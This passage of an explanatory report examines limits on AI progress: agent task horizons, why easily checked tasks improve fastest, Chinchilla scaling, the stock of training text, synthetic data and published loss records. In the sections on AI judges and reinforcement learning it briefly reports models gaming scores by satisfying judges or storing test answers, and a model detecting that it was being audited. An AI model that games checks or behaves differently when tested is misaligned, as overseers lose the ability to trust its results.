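AI companies see a similar gap in their own work. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company's agents could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decided which ideas and results to pursue. In November, a second OpenAI post under the same title gave figures for everyday use. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. That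 is close to an even chance at roughly three hours, about a ninth of METR's 27 hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the investor and author Ramez Naam compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. Faisal reported that, at 80% success, Naam's horizons for real work were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, and that the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam also found that this gap had widened since June.

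Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to the project, whom it compares to a new hire or a freelancer. An employee who knows the code might finish the same task in a fraction of the time, and in an office the employee's time is what matters. Real requests can also be vague or impossible. If 15% of them were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, so its 80% horizon would look tiny even if it were very capable. Naam's multiples also rely on converting Epoch's index into METR hours rather than on METR's own tests of those models.

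Even so, OpenAI's internal figures are hard to explain by compounding errors alone. If its agents succeed on 50% of tasks that take two or three hours and 80% of tasks that take 16 minutes, the ratio of the shorter length to the longer is about 0.1, well below GPT-5's 0.18 on METR's tasks. Task length therefore predicts failure less well in OpenAI's internal work than in METR's tests, and something else about the internal tasks must decide many of the outcomes.

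### Why a cheap score matters

The most likely explanation is that some tasks are easier to check than others. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each of a model's many attempts at a task. A computer can run a program against its tests, or check a formal proof line by line, thousands of times a day. To train a model this way to design evaluations for METR, someone would have to judge each design. If that took an expert an hour, a thousand attempts would take a thousand hours of expert time, for one small part of one training run. A choice of research direction is even harder to score, because the result may not be known for a year, and by then it also reflects many other decisions.

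Developers can use an AI model as the judge instead, but a model trained this way learns to produce whatever the judge scores highly, which may not be good work. Epoch found that models rate their own output above better human work, which suggests that they are poor judges.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports this account. It found faster progress on three measures, all centered on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically and developers have concentrated their training. It found no speedup on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test in which models work without outside tools, a setup that recent training has not focused on. Epoch AI cautioned that it had little earlier data on that test, so it could have missed a change.

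Whether work can be checked does not explain every result. An experiment can score the training method that Epoch asked for by measuring how much it helps. But each experiment takes time and money, so a model cannot learn from thousands of failures as it can with a proof. OpenAI's agents failed most often at writing inference code, even though tests can show whether such code runs. Its speed on real hardware and its fit with a large system that other people keep changing are harder to score. It makes more sense to place tasks on a scale, from work that a computer can score in seconds to work that people still disagree about years later, than to divide them into checkable and uncheckable.

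### Whether skill carries over

If skill learned on checkable tasks carries over to other tasks, developers can improve models' judgment by continuing to train them on mathematics and code. If it does not, developers will need a new way to score work in each field, and the forecast that models will always need supervision could hold for much of the economy even as AI continues to prove theorems.

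Those who expect skill to carry over to open-ended work can point to mathematics, where finding a proof takes ideas even though checking one is mechanical. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said the AI proof contained a completely new construction. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, although at very different levels, and its staff rate the evaluation designs higher than they did a year ago. Open-ended work also includes much that can be checked. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested already did the engineering, so a smaller share of the job remains for people.

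The sceptics reply that the remaining share may decide whether the rest was worth doing. Both of those research projects were soundly engineered, but the original authors still turned them down. The two models that tie on Epoch's index differ by 17 points on Epoch's real work, so benchmark scores, which come mostly from checkable questions, are a poor guide to performance on uncheckable ones. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed METR's new tasks, told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that models fell short on them.

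The improvement in METR's ratings counts against the strongest sceptical view, that judgment does not improve at all. It does not show that judgment is keeping pace, and the internal figures from OpenAI and Google suggest that it is not. METR has only a few tasks of this kind, and Matt Putz, one of its researchers, expects trends on them to remain hard to establish. For now, the claim that AI will go on failing at long tasks is wrong about work that a computer can check, but it still holds for research in which a person has to choose the question and judge whether the answer is any good.

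## How much good training text is left

In the third step of the forecast, developers run short of good training data. How much a shortage would slow progress depends on how much each extra token improves a model and whether a larger model can make up for missing text.

### Why a larger model cannot replace missing data

Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted a formula that predicts a model's pretraining loss from its size and its data:

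L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the model's average penalty per token for predicting text badly. The penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is never fully predictable. A and α determine how much loss comes from the model's limited size and how quickly that part shrinks as the model grows. B and β do the same for limited data.

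Hoffmann and colleagues' main conclusion was that a developer who doubles the size of a model should also double its training data. Researchers call this the Chinchilla law, after the model the group built to test it. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, while the older Gopher had 280 billion. It took the same computing power to train but used four times as much text, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so under this law a developer with a hundred times the computing power should build a model ten times larger and train it on ten times as much text.

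If the developer has no more text to add, making the model larger only shrinks the term A/N^α towards zero. The loss therefore approaches E + B/D^β but cannot go below it, however large the model.

The original constants were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the original results from a chart and found that the published formula fitted them poorly. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which overstates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. They later confirmed that their fitting program had also stopped too early. The faulty constants implied that the best ratio was about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the corrected ones imply about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

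| Fit | E | A | α | B | β | Data term, 15 trillion tokens | Data term, 300 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 | 0.084 | 0.036 |
| The same, unrounded | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 0.072 | 0.031 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 | 0.032 | 0.011 |

The last two columns give B/D^β for 15 trillion tokens, about what Meta used for Llama 3 in 2024, and for 300 trillion, Epoch AI's estimate of the usable stock of public text. With the corrected constants, a model with a trillion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens has a predicted loss of 1.881. Making the model ten times larger lowers that to 1.863, and an infinitely large model would reach 1.849. Training the trillion-parameter model on 300 trillion tokens instead gives 1.860.

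Increasing the training data from 15 trillion tokens to 300 trillion therefore lowers the loss by 0.021, or about 1%. That raises the probability the model assigns to the correct next token by about 2% on average. The effect compounds over a passage, so the model would assign a typical 1,000-token text more than a billion times the probability. The formula does not predict how much better the model would be at useful work.

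The figures for 300 trillion tokens are also a long extrapolation, since the largest dataset in the original experiment was 600 times smaller. The standard error of the corrected B is more than half of B itself. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) points out that researchers choose the fitting program's starting values by rule of thumb. The advice to scale models and data together is better supported. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested it under various changes to the original analysis and confirmed it.

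### How Epoch AI sized the stock

In 2022, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues forecast in *Will we run out of ML data?* that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026, meaning that a single training run would use the whole stock. Developers could still train other models on the same text.

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues revised their estimate in 2024 in *Will we run out of data?* They estimated that Google's index held about 250 billion pages. Using Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages that supplies most open training sets, they found that a page had an average of 7,000 bytes of text. At about four bytes per token, that gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that allowed for the uncertainty in each figure gave a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. The main weakness is the size of Google's index, which could be anywhere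 from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion pages.

Villalobos and colleagues then adjusted for quality and repetition. Based on filtering experiments, they judged that developers could train on 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without significantly harming performance. They also assumed that training on the same text more than once, which helps less each time, could make the effective stock three to five times as large. Epoch AI's post on the paper puts the resulting stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Without repetition, the 300 trillion estimate would be 60 trillion to 100 trillion tokens.

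The researchers projected demand for training text in two ways to estimate when it would run out. The first projection extended the growth in training sets, which was 2.4-fold a year across about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024. The second started from how much computing power developers were likely to have and applied the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens of training text per parameter. Weighting the two equally, the researchers estimated that the largest training run would use as much text as the entire stock in 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032. Many developers train small models on more text than the rule recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. At five times the recommended ratio, the text would run out about a year earlier.

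Epoch AI last revised its estimates in *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned. It still puts the stock of public human text at between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens, and it estimates that training sets grow 2.7-fold a year. On that trend, Epoch AI expects that a training run could use all of this text before 2030. It does not expect data as a whole to run out by then, because developers can also train on images, video and model-generated text.

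### Whether the forecast has held

Many leading developers no longer disclose how much text they use. The Batch's *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier, Muse Spark 1.1 Undercuts Competitors* lists the training data for both of these 2026 models as undisclosed. Most available figures come from makers of open models. Meta gave a figure for Llama 2 at its release in 2023, and Alibaba did the same for Qwen3 in 2025. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) lists the figures for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The 2026 figures are from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), *Motif 3* (2026), *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026).

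| Model | Year | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 2023 | 2 trillion |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | 15.6 trillion |
| Qwen2.5 | 2024 | 18 trillion |
| Qwen3 | 2025 | About 36 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion |
| Beam | 2026 | 23.8 trillion, of which 13.7 trillion different |
| Motif 3 | 2026 | 12.5 trillion |
| Mellum2 | 2026 | 10.6 trillion |
| A.X K2 | 2026 | 8.2 trillion |

If training sets had grown 2.4-fold a year since Llama 3, the largest would have reached about 90 trillion tokens by mid-2026. The largest in the table are well under half that, and they barely changed between 2025 and 2026. If growth resumed at that rate from DeepSeek-V4's level, a training run would use all 300 trillion tokens in about two and a half years, around the end of 2028. That is close to the 2024 forecast's central date, so that forecast still looks reasonable, but the 2022 forecast was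 too early.

Slower growth in these figures does not show that text is already scarce. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes a pause in the growth of pretraining to a shortage of chips and to more efficient ways of turning computing power into performance. The largest closed models may also have used far more text than any model in the table.

### What makes text good

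There is no standard measure of text quality. Villalobos and colleagues count one dataset as better than another of similar size if models trained on it perform better. In practice, developers extract the readable text from web pages, discard spam and gibberish, and remove duplicates. Some also score the remaining pages and keep only the best.

Filtering and deduplicating ordinary web pages can make them more useful than collections that people have chosen by hand. Villalobos and colleagues report that Penedo and colleagues (2023) filtered and deduplicated Common Crawl down to 5 trillion tokens, and that models trained on the result beat models trained on curated text. This helps explain why running out of training text now looks further away than it did in 2022.

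Stricter filtering can improve a model but leaves less text. Marion and colleagues (2023) started with a sample of Common Crawl that ordinary filters had already cut to a fifth of its size. They ranked the remaining text by perplexity, a measure of how badly another model predicts a text, and got the best results when they discarded half of it, leaving a tenth of the original sample. Adding the rest back seemed to bring no benefit over repeating that tenth.

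The gains from selection are modest, however. Villalobos and colleagues note that Marion's pruning helped less than tripling the dataset would have, and that another selection method helped about as much as 20% more data. At the old growth rate of 2.4-fold a year, filtering could therefore delay a shortage only by months.

Beam's training mixture shows which kinds of text its developers most wanted more of. They used their 3.6 trillion unique tokens of code 2.3 times on average, their 2.7 trillion tokens of science and mathematics 2.1 times, and their English web pages 1.5 times. They repeated this text even though they used only about 70% of the web text they had in other languages.

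The scarcity of training text also varies by language. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese makes up 1.3% of the world's web content. The Chinese government plans to build national AI datasets by 2028.

### Records of specialised work

In GO-Science's "Slow Burn" scenario, progress slows after 2028 partly because there are too few good datasets for specialised work. Public text has plenty of medical facts but few records of how a doctor worked towards a diagnosis. Liu and Duan (2026) argue in *AI三大投入中，普通企业只有一张牌*, a commentary published on the Chinese business news site Yicai, that such records of professional judgement barely exist online. Their other examples are how a lawyer worked through a case file, a fund manager's reasoning before a trade, and a repair engineer's hunch about a fault.

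In many fields, experts don't write down the reasoning behind their decisions. A patient's file contains the diagnosis but not the alternatives the doctor considered and rejected. Privacy rules keep the file inside the hospital, and only a good doctor can label it well. It may also take years to learn whether the treatment worked. Factories have plenty of data, but it is in incompatible systems from different suppliers. When an experienced engineer keeps a production line running despite an odd reading, there is often no record of the decision.

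Liu and Duan treat programming as an exception that helps explain why good training text is scarce in other fields. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, hosts more than 500 million projects. Many include the history of every change, along with the reviews and arguments that led to it. A computer can check whether the code runs, and programmers add more every day. Open-source licences settled many of the questions about reuse decades before anyone wanted to train models on the code. This fits the results of METR's and Epoch AI's tests, in which models do best at programming and worst at work that depends on judgement.

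Some of the missing records are in private hands. *Rethinking AI data*, from the OECD's AI policy site, describes large volumes of data locked in organisations' own databases. Other records have to be created, and a growing industry sells them. Yao (2026), in *大模型竞争进入下半场*, reports that Snorkel AI, which sells ready-made training sets built with experts, was valued at more than $3.5 billion, triple its valuation a year earlier, while its revenue grew 18-fold.

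Such a dataset can be small. Yao describes a project in which specialists at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center worked with Snorkel AI on a model that finds patients with one type of cancer for clinical trials. They wrote eight rules for classifying medical records and refined them against 3,200 expert-labelled records. The model was 93% accurate. But it does only one job, and a general assistant would need a similar dataset for each of thousands of jobs.

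### Shrinking access

Even text on the open web is becoming harder to collect. The Batch reports that Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for nearly 20% of the internet, announced new default settings from 15 September 2026. On pages with advertisements, the settings block crawlers (programs that copy web pages automatically) that gather text for AI training. They still allow crawlers that only index pages for search engines, but block Google's and Microsoft's, which do both. Website owners can change the settings, and Cloudflare is building a system that would let them charge crawlers for each visit.

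Blocking barely reduces the existing stock, since developers already have copies of the old pages. Villalobos and colleagues expected the indexed web to grow by no more than 10% a year, so developers who lost access to every new page would miss only a small part of the total each year. Blocking hurts new entrants more, because they have neither the old copies nor the money for deals with publishers. The default settings also block agents that fetch pages on a user's behalf. If many sites keep those settings, it will be harder for models to look up facts they haven't learned, and looking up facts is one of the better remedies for hallucination.

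Developers have begun to pay for access to data. Liu and Duan put Google's deal for Reddit's discussions at about $60 million a year and OpenAI's five-year agreement with News Corp at more than $250 million. The largest sum they mention is the $14.3 billion that Meta paid in June 2025 for about 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. Permission can also cover only some uses. *Something changed in how AI gets fed* (Lorica, 2026) describes an academic publisher that let AI research products retrieve passages from selected books.

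Books have been the main subject of the copyright fight. The Pile, an early open training set, included Books3, a collection of pirated books. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports that Meta trained the first three generations of its Llama models on Books3. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta* in June 2025 because the writers who sued had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. He also warned that developers could lose similar cases if plaintiffs presented better evidence.

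That same week, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use, and so was scanning print copies that the company had bought, but keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed that September to settle for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. At $20 a copy, buying those books would have cost about $10 million. The settlement was therefore a price for piracy and is a poor guide to what lawful training data costs.

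If courts did require developers to pay for training itself, the bill could be very large. A 100,000-word book is about 130,000 tokens, so $3,000 a book is more than two cents a token. At that rate, 15 trillion tokens would cost over $300 billion. No developer could license the whole web at that price, although most web text would surely be worth far less per token than a book.

A developer who wanted to avoid the question could use only text that is free to copy, but there is not enough of it. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that The Pile went offline after criticism of its copyrighted content, and that researchers replaced it with the Common Pile. According to *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), the new collection has 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. At four bytes a token, that is about 2 trillion tokens. With the corrected Chinchilla constants,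 the data term would be 0.066, about twice its value at 15 trillion tokens.

### A hard limit or a higher price

Those who see data as a hard limit can point out that demand for text grew 2.4-fold a year, while the web grows by at most about 10%. Even if the web grew by 20% a year for a decade, the extra text would meet only about one more year of growth in demand. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that social media and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens of private text, but adding all of it would delay exhaustion by only a year and a half and would seriously violate people's privacy.

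Developers also cannot pay people to write enough. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, would produce 70 trillion words in a year. Their wages would come to hundreds of billions of dollars, and there is no reason to think that text written to fill a quota would be any good. Yao warns that AI-generated pages are filling the web and making new crawls less useful. Under the Chinchilla law, no amount of computing power can compensate for a shortage of good text. Data Stewards' *AI summer, data winter* suggests that progress may be nearing a "structural ceiling".

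The argument that a data shortage would only raise costs starts from the same law. The law's constants describe one training method, and researchers keep finding better methods. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 2.5 each year, partly because newer methods learn more from the same text. They could not say how much of the fall came from this. The law's data term is also already small, so more of the same web text would bring only limited improvement, even if it were free.

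The most valuable data may also be affordable, because developers need much less of it. Epoch AI cites an estimate that reasoning training for DeepSeek-R1 used tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and answers, from which the model generated trillions more tokens. Someone typing 40 words a minute could produce 30 million tokens in about 10,000 hours. If experts took a hundred times as long to devise and check the problems, and charged $100 an hour, the total would be $100 million, which is a lot for a start-up but little for a company planning to spend billions on chips.

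For general text, the second case is stronger at present. The disclosed training sets are still about a tenth of the estimated stock, and developers have ways to stretch what they have. Villalobos and colleagues thought developers would probably overcome the shortage. But by their estimate, collecting more web pages will stop working within a few years, perhaps as early as 2028, and progress will then depend on the alternatives.

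For specialised work, money solves only part of the data shortage. A developer can pay doctors to explain their reasoning, or pay a hospital for access to its records. But if the only way to tell good reasoning from bad is to see how patients are doing five years later, the data will take five years to collect at any price. In fields like that, a shortage of data could slow AI progress even while AI continues to improve quickly at mathematics and code.

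## What can replace human text

When new text runs short, developers can train on the old text again, generate more with a model, train models on tasks that a computer can score, or pay experts to write what the web lacks. Each option has limits. The most direct evidence on whether pretraining is levelling off is a record of pretraining loss that OpenAI published in November 2026.

### Repeating the same text

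In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues measured how much a model gains from additional passes through its training data, called epochs. According to the summary of their results in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), training for up to about four epochs was almost as good as training on new text. Meaningful gains continued to about 16 epochs and ended at 40.

*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) estimates how much new text repeated tokens can replace. Chai and Xiong trained models of 23 million to 361 million parameters for up to 16 epochs, then calculated how much new text a model of the same size would need to reach the same loss in one pass. Suppose a model that reads one billion tokens four times does as well as one that reads 3.4 billion different tokens once. The three billion repeated tokens replaced 2.4 billion new ones, so each was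 worth 0.8 of a new token.

In these tests, a token read on the second pass through the data was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a new one. The average value of a repeated token fell with more passes, reaching half that of a new token after four or five passes in models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten in models trained on 300 tokens per parameter. At that average, reading a text five times is as good as having three times as much text, and reading it ten times is as good as having 5.5 times as much. Epoch AI's estimate of 300 trillion usable tokens already includes a similar factor for repetition, so applying it again would count the gain twice.

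A model that repeats its training text too many times starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting anything else. A larger model can memorise more. On a fixed amount of text, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about four for one with 2 billion. For a stock of 500 million tokens, Chai and Xiong's formula predicts the lowest loss for a model with 164 million parameters trained for about five epochs. Within the range they tested, using more computing power than that would make the model worse.

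In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues looked for training methods that would push this limit back. They limited the training text to 200 million tokens but did not limit computing power. With the standard method, a model of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million. They fixed this with much stronger weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step and so discourages memorising. The largest models needed over 30 times the usual amount. Loss then fell steadily as the models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43.

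Averaging the predictions of several models lowered the loss further. Kim and colleagues trained models of 300 million parameters that differed only in their random starting values and the order of the data. Averaging the predictions of three gave a loss below 3.43, the estimated minimum for a single model of any size. When the researchers combined repetition, weight decay, larger models and averaging, they estimated that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the result. Running many models at once takes a lot of computing power, but one small model trained to imitate eight of them kept 83% of the benefit.

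If that saving held for frontier models, it would cover a little under two years of growth in demand for text at the old rate of 2.4-fold a year. The fitted trends suggest that the saving would persist with more data. But DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on about 165,000 times as much text as Kim and colleagues used in their main experiment, so the exact figure is too uncertain to plan around.

### Text written by models

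Models can generate as much text as a developer will pay for. The best-known objection to training on this text is model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models lose variety and then accuracy. Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated it in *Nature* in 2024 by training a small language model on Wikipedia articles, training the next model on its output, and repeating the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits.

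A simpler case shows why variety shrinks. Suppose people's heights have a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, and so a variance of 100. A model learns from ten people's heights by calculating their average and their variance around it. Those heights lie closer to their own average than to the true one, so the variance comes out too low, typically by a tenth. The first model therefore learns a variance of about 90. A second model that learns from ten heights generated by the first arrives at about 81. By the tenth model the variance is about 35, and almost no very tall or very short people remain.

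When language models are trained on text generated by earlier models, rare facts disappear first. If a fact appears in one passage in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 passages has a 37% chance of missing it, and a model trained only on that sample can't pass it on to the next model.

The usual reply is that developers do not throw the human text away. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, showed that errors stay within a limit if each generation's output is an addition to the earlier data and not a replacement for it. The same holds for the heights. Let each new model learn from the ten real people and from every height that earlier models generated. The average variance learned by model number t is then the previous one multiplied by

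1 − 1/(10t²)

The second model learns a variance of about 88, the tenth about 85, and no later model falls below about 84 on average.

This prevents collapse, but the variance doesn't rise back above 90. Ten people provide limited information about human height, and a model fitted to their heights cannot create more by sampling from itself. Generated text is worth training on only if it draws on something outside the model, such as a document to rewrite or a program that checks the answer.

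Rewriting documents seems to help. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, compared it with plain repetition in its 2025 report on the model Kimi K2. An early version of the model that read a collection of encyclopaedia text ten times got about 24% of SimpleQA questions right. When it read ten different rewrites once each, it got about 29%. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models. With larger datasets, models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster, and training on invented textbooks alone gave worse results in many fields.

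So rewriting helps a model learn more from the facts a developer already has, but it does not supply missing ones. A stranger's birthday that appears nowhere on the web could appear in the rewrites only as a guess.

Much depends on whether generated text keeps helping at frontier scale. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of training methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better datasets cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The effect of better data may be smaller in large models, which have room for some bad text. Patel and Han point out that people are not producing another internet's worth of text and that developers can filter the existing text only so far. If generated text adds little, they expect the main source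 of pretraining progress to run out. They had no particular reason to think it would add little, and they did not test this.

### Practice with a score

In reinforcement learning, the outside information comes from whatever checks the model's answers. Suppose a model tries a programming task 64 times and four attempts pass the tests. Training makes those four solutions more likely, so the model learns from text that no person wrote. Unlike in the height example, the model's own output does not pull it towards the average, because training reinforces only the output that passes. This is how DeepSeek-R1 could generate most of the text used to train its reasoning.

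However, tasks become less useful as models master them. A pass-or-fail verdict carries the most information, one bit, when the model has an even chance of passing. At a 1% chance, it carries 0.08 bits on average. If the model always passes or always fails, the verdict carries no information, so a developer whose models keep improving has to keep building harder tasks.

The gains have been large, and they owe little to extra text. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared the pretraining loss of several models with a capability index that combines many benchmarks. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports the figures in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different text, so losses can be compared only between models from the same company.

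| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text about equally well, yet o3 scores 22 points higher. By comparison, Claude Fable 5.1 beat Fable 5 by fewer than five points. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower.

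Each task needs an instruction, a working copy of the software or files, and a way to check the result. If a programmer spends ten hours on each at $100 an hour, 10,000 tasks cost $10 million. Long tasks cost far more, because someone has to confirm that a job lasting several days can be done. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such training environments over the following year.

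The other weakness is the checker. If a program's tests cover only five inputs, a model can pass by storing the five expected answers. When real attempts to solve the problem pass one time in ten and stored answers pass every time, training favours storing answers. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, according to 机器之心, and Kaplan warns that heavy training can turn a mistake in even one of them into a general habit of chasing scores. He linked some of the company's recent alignment incidents, in which models misbehaved, to damaged environments.

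A shortage of text would probably push developers to rely on this method more, with smaller base models and heavier reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks that would be the riskier direction. Anthropic post-trained four of its models in the same batch, then audited them for misaligned behaviour. On a scale where lower is better, the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67. Kaplan calls this preliminary evidence, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to detect that it was being tested.

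### Paying experts

Developers hire people to check work that no program can check. Investors have put a high value on companies that organise this, including Snorkel AI and Mercor. Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other professionals to write and grade training material, raised money in October 2025 at a valuation of $10 billion. But a valuation reflects what investors expect to earn, so it is weak evidence of how much the data improves a model.

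Increasingly, the useful thing for people to write is a marking scheme, like those in Harvey's legal benchmark, rather than an essay. Grading a thousand attempts by hand costs $100,000 if each takes a lawyer an hour at $100 an hour. If the lawyer instead spends ten hours writing a marking scheme for an AI judge to apply, the human work costs $1,000, or $1 per attempt. This brings the economics of legal drafting much closer to those of programming.

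The saving depends on the AI judge. A model can learn to satisfy every listed criterion and still write a memorandum that a partner would reject, just as it can learn the answers to five tests. The expert also has to know what good work looks like when writing the criteria, which is reasonable to expect for a contract review but much less so for a choice of research direction. Developers can buy a great deal of data for work between these cases, but they have to buy it one profession at a time.

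### OpenAI's loss record

If the shortage of text were already holding back pretraining, loss should be flattening. Developers kept loss figures secret until 22 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published them. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) argued that developers should use the measure to agree on shared safety limits, and that this mattered more than what competitors might learn from it.

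OpenAI measured its base models' loss, the same measure used in the scaling laws, on a fixed collection of its own code that it had kept out of their training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). It was 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, and 0.732 for an unreleased model from the same month. This means the typical probability that the model gave to the correct next token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 40% for GPT-4, 47% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 48% for the unreleased model.

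Most of the later progress came within a year. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to METR's copy of the data, which covers 13 models. They left the unreleased model out of the fit. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Other reasonable fits put the later rate at four to ten times the earlier one, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

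#### What could explain the drop

Part of the bend may come from the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer one cuts text into fewer, longer tokens, each token is harder to guess, and an equally good model gets a higher loss. Without a correction, the change would hide some of the progress before 2025 and make the later fall look more sudden. It would not explain the fall among the 2026 models unless OpenAI had changed tokenizers again. OpenAI also concedes that the test collection is small. Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

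The choice of test text is a bigger problem here. A developer can lower the loss on code by adding more code to the training mixture, without making the model better at predicting medical notes. Code is also the least scarce kind of text and the easiest to generate and check. A record based on medical or legal files might look quite different.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong post, offers a mundane explanation for the recent speed of AI progress. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and its data centres kept growing. When it solved the problem around March 2026, two years of progress arrived at once. This fits well with Mowshowitz's observation that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. On this account, OpenAI has been catching up, and the recent speed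 should not last.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, provides a partial check from Anthropic's own record. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.02 a year. An unreleased model from November reached 0.225, a fall of about 0.043 a year since April, which is roughly double the earlier pace but far short of sevenfold. Even the doubling slightly overstates the recent pace, because the latest model has not been released. Techkoll reports that METR attributes part of the difference to OpenAI's loss having been fairly flat while Anthropic's kept falling, which again suggests that OpenAI was catching up.

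Catching up cannot fully explain the acceleration if Anthropic also sped up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the findings of METR's 11-week examination of research at Anthropic. METR found that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. It tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. The size of the acceleration is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. AI agents are good at testing one dataset against another, so they could also speed up the search for better training data.

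#### How far it counts against a data limit

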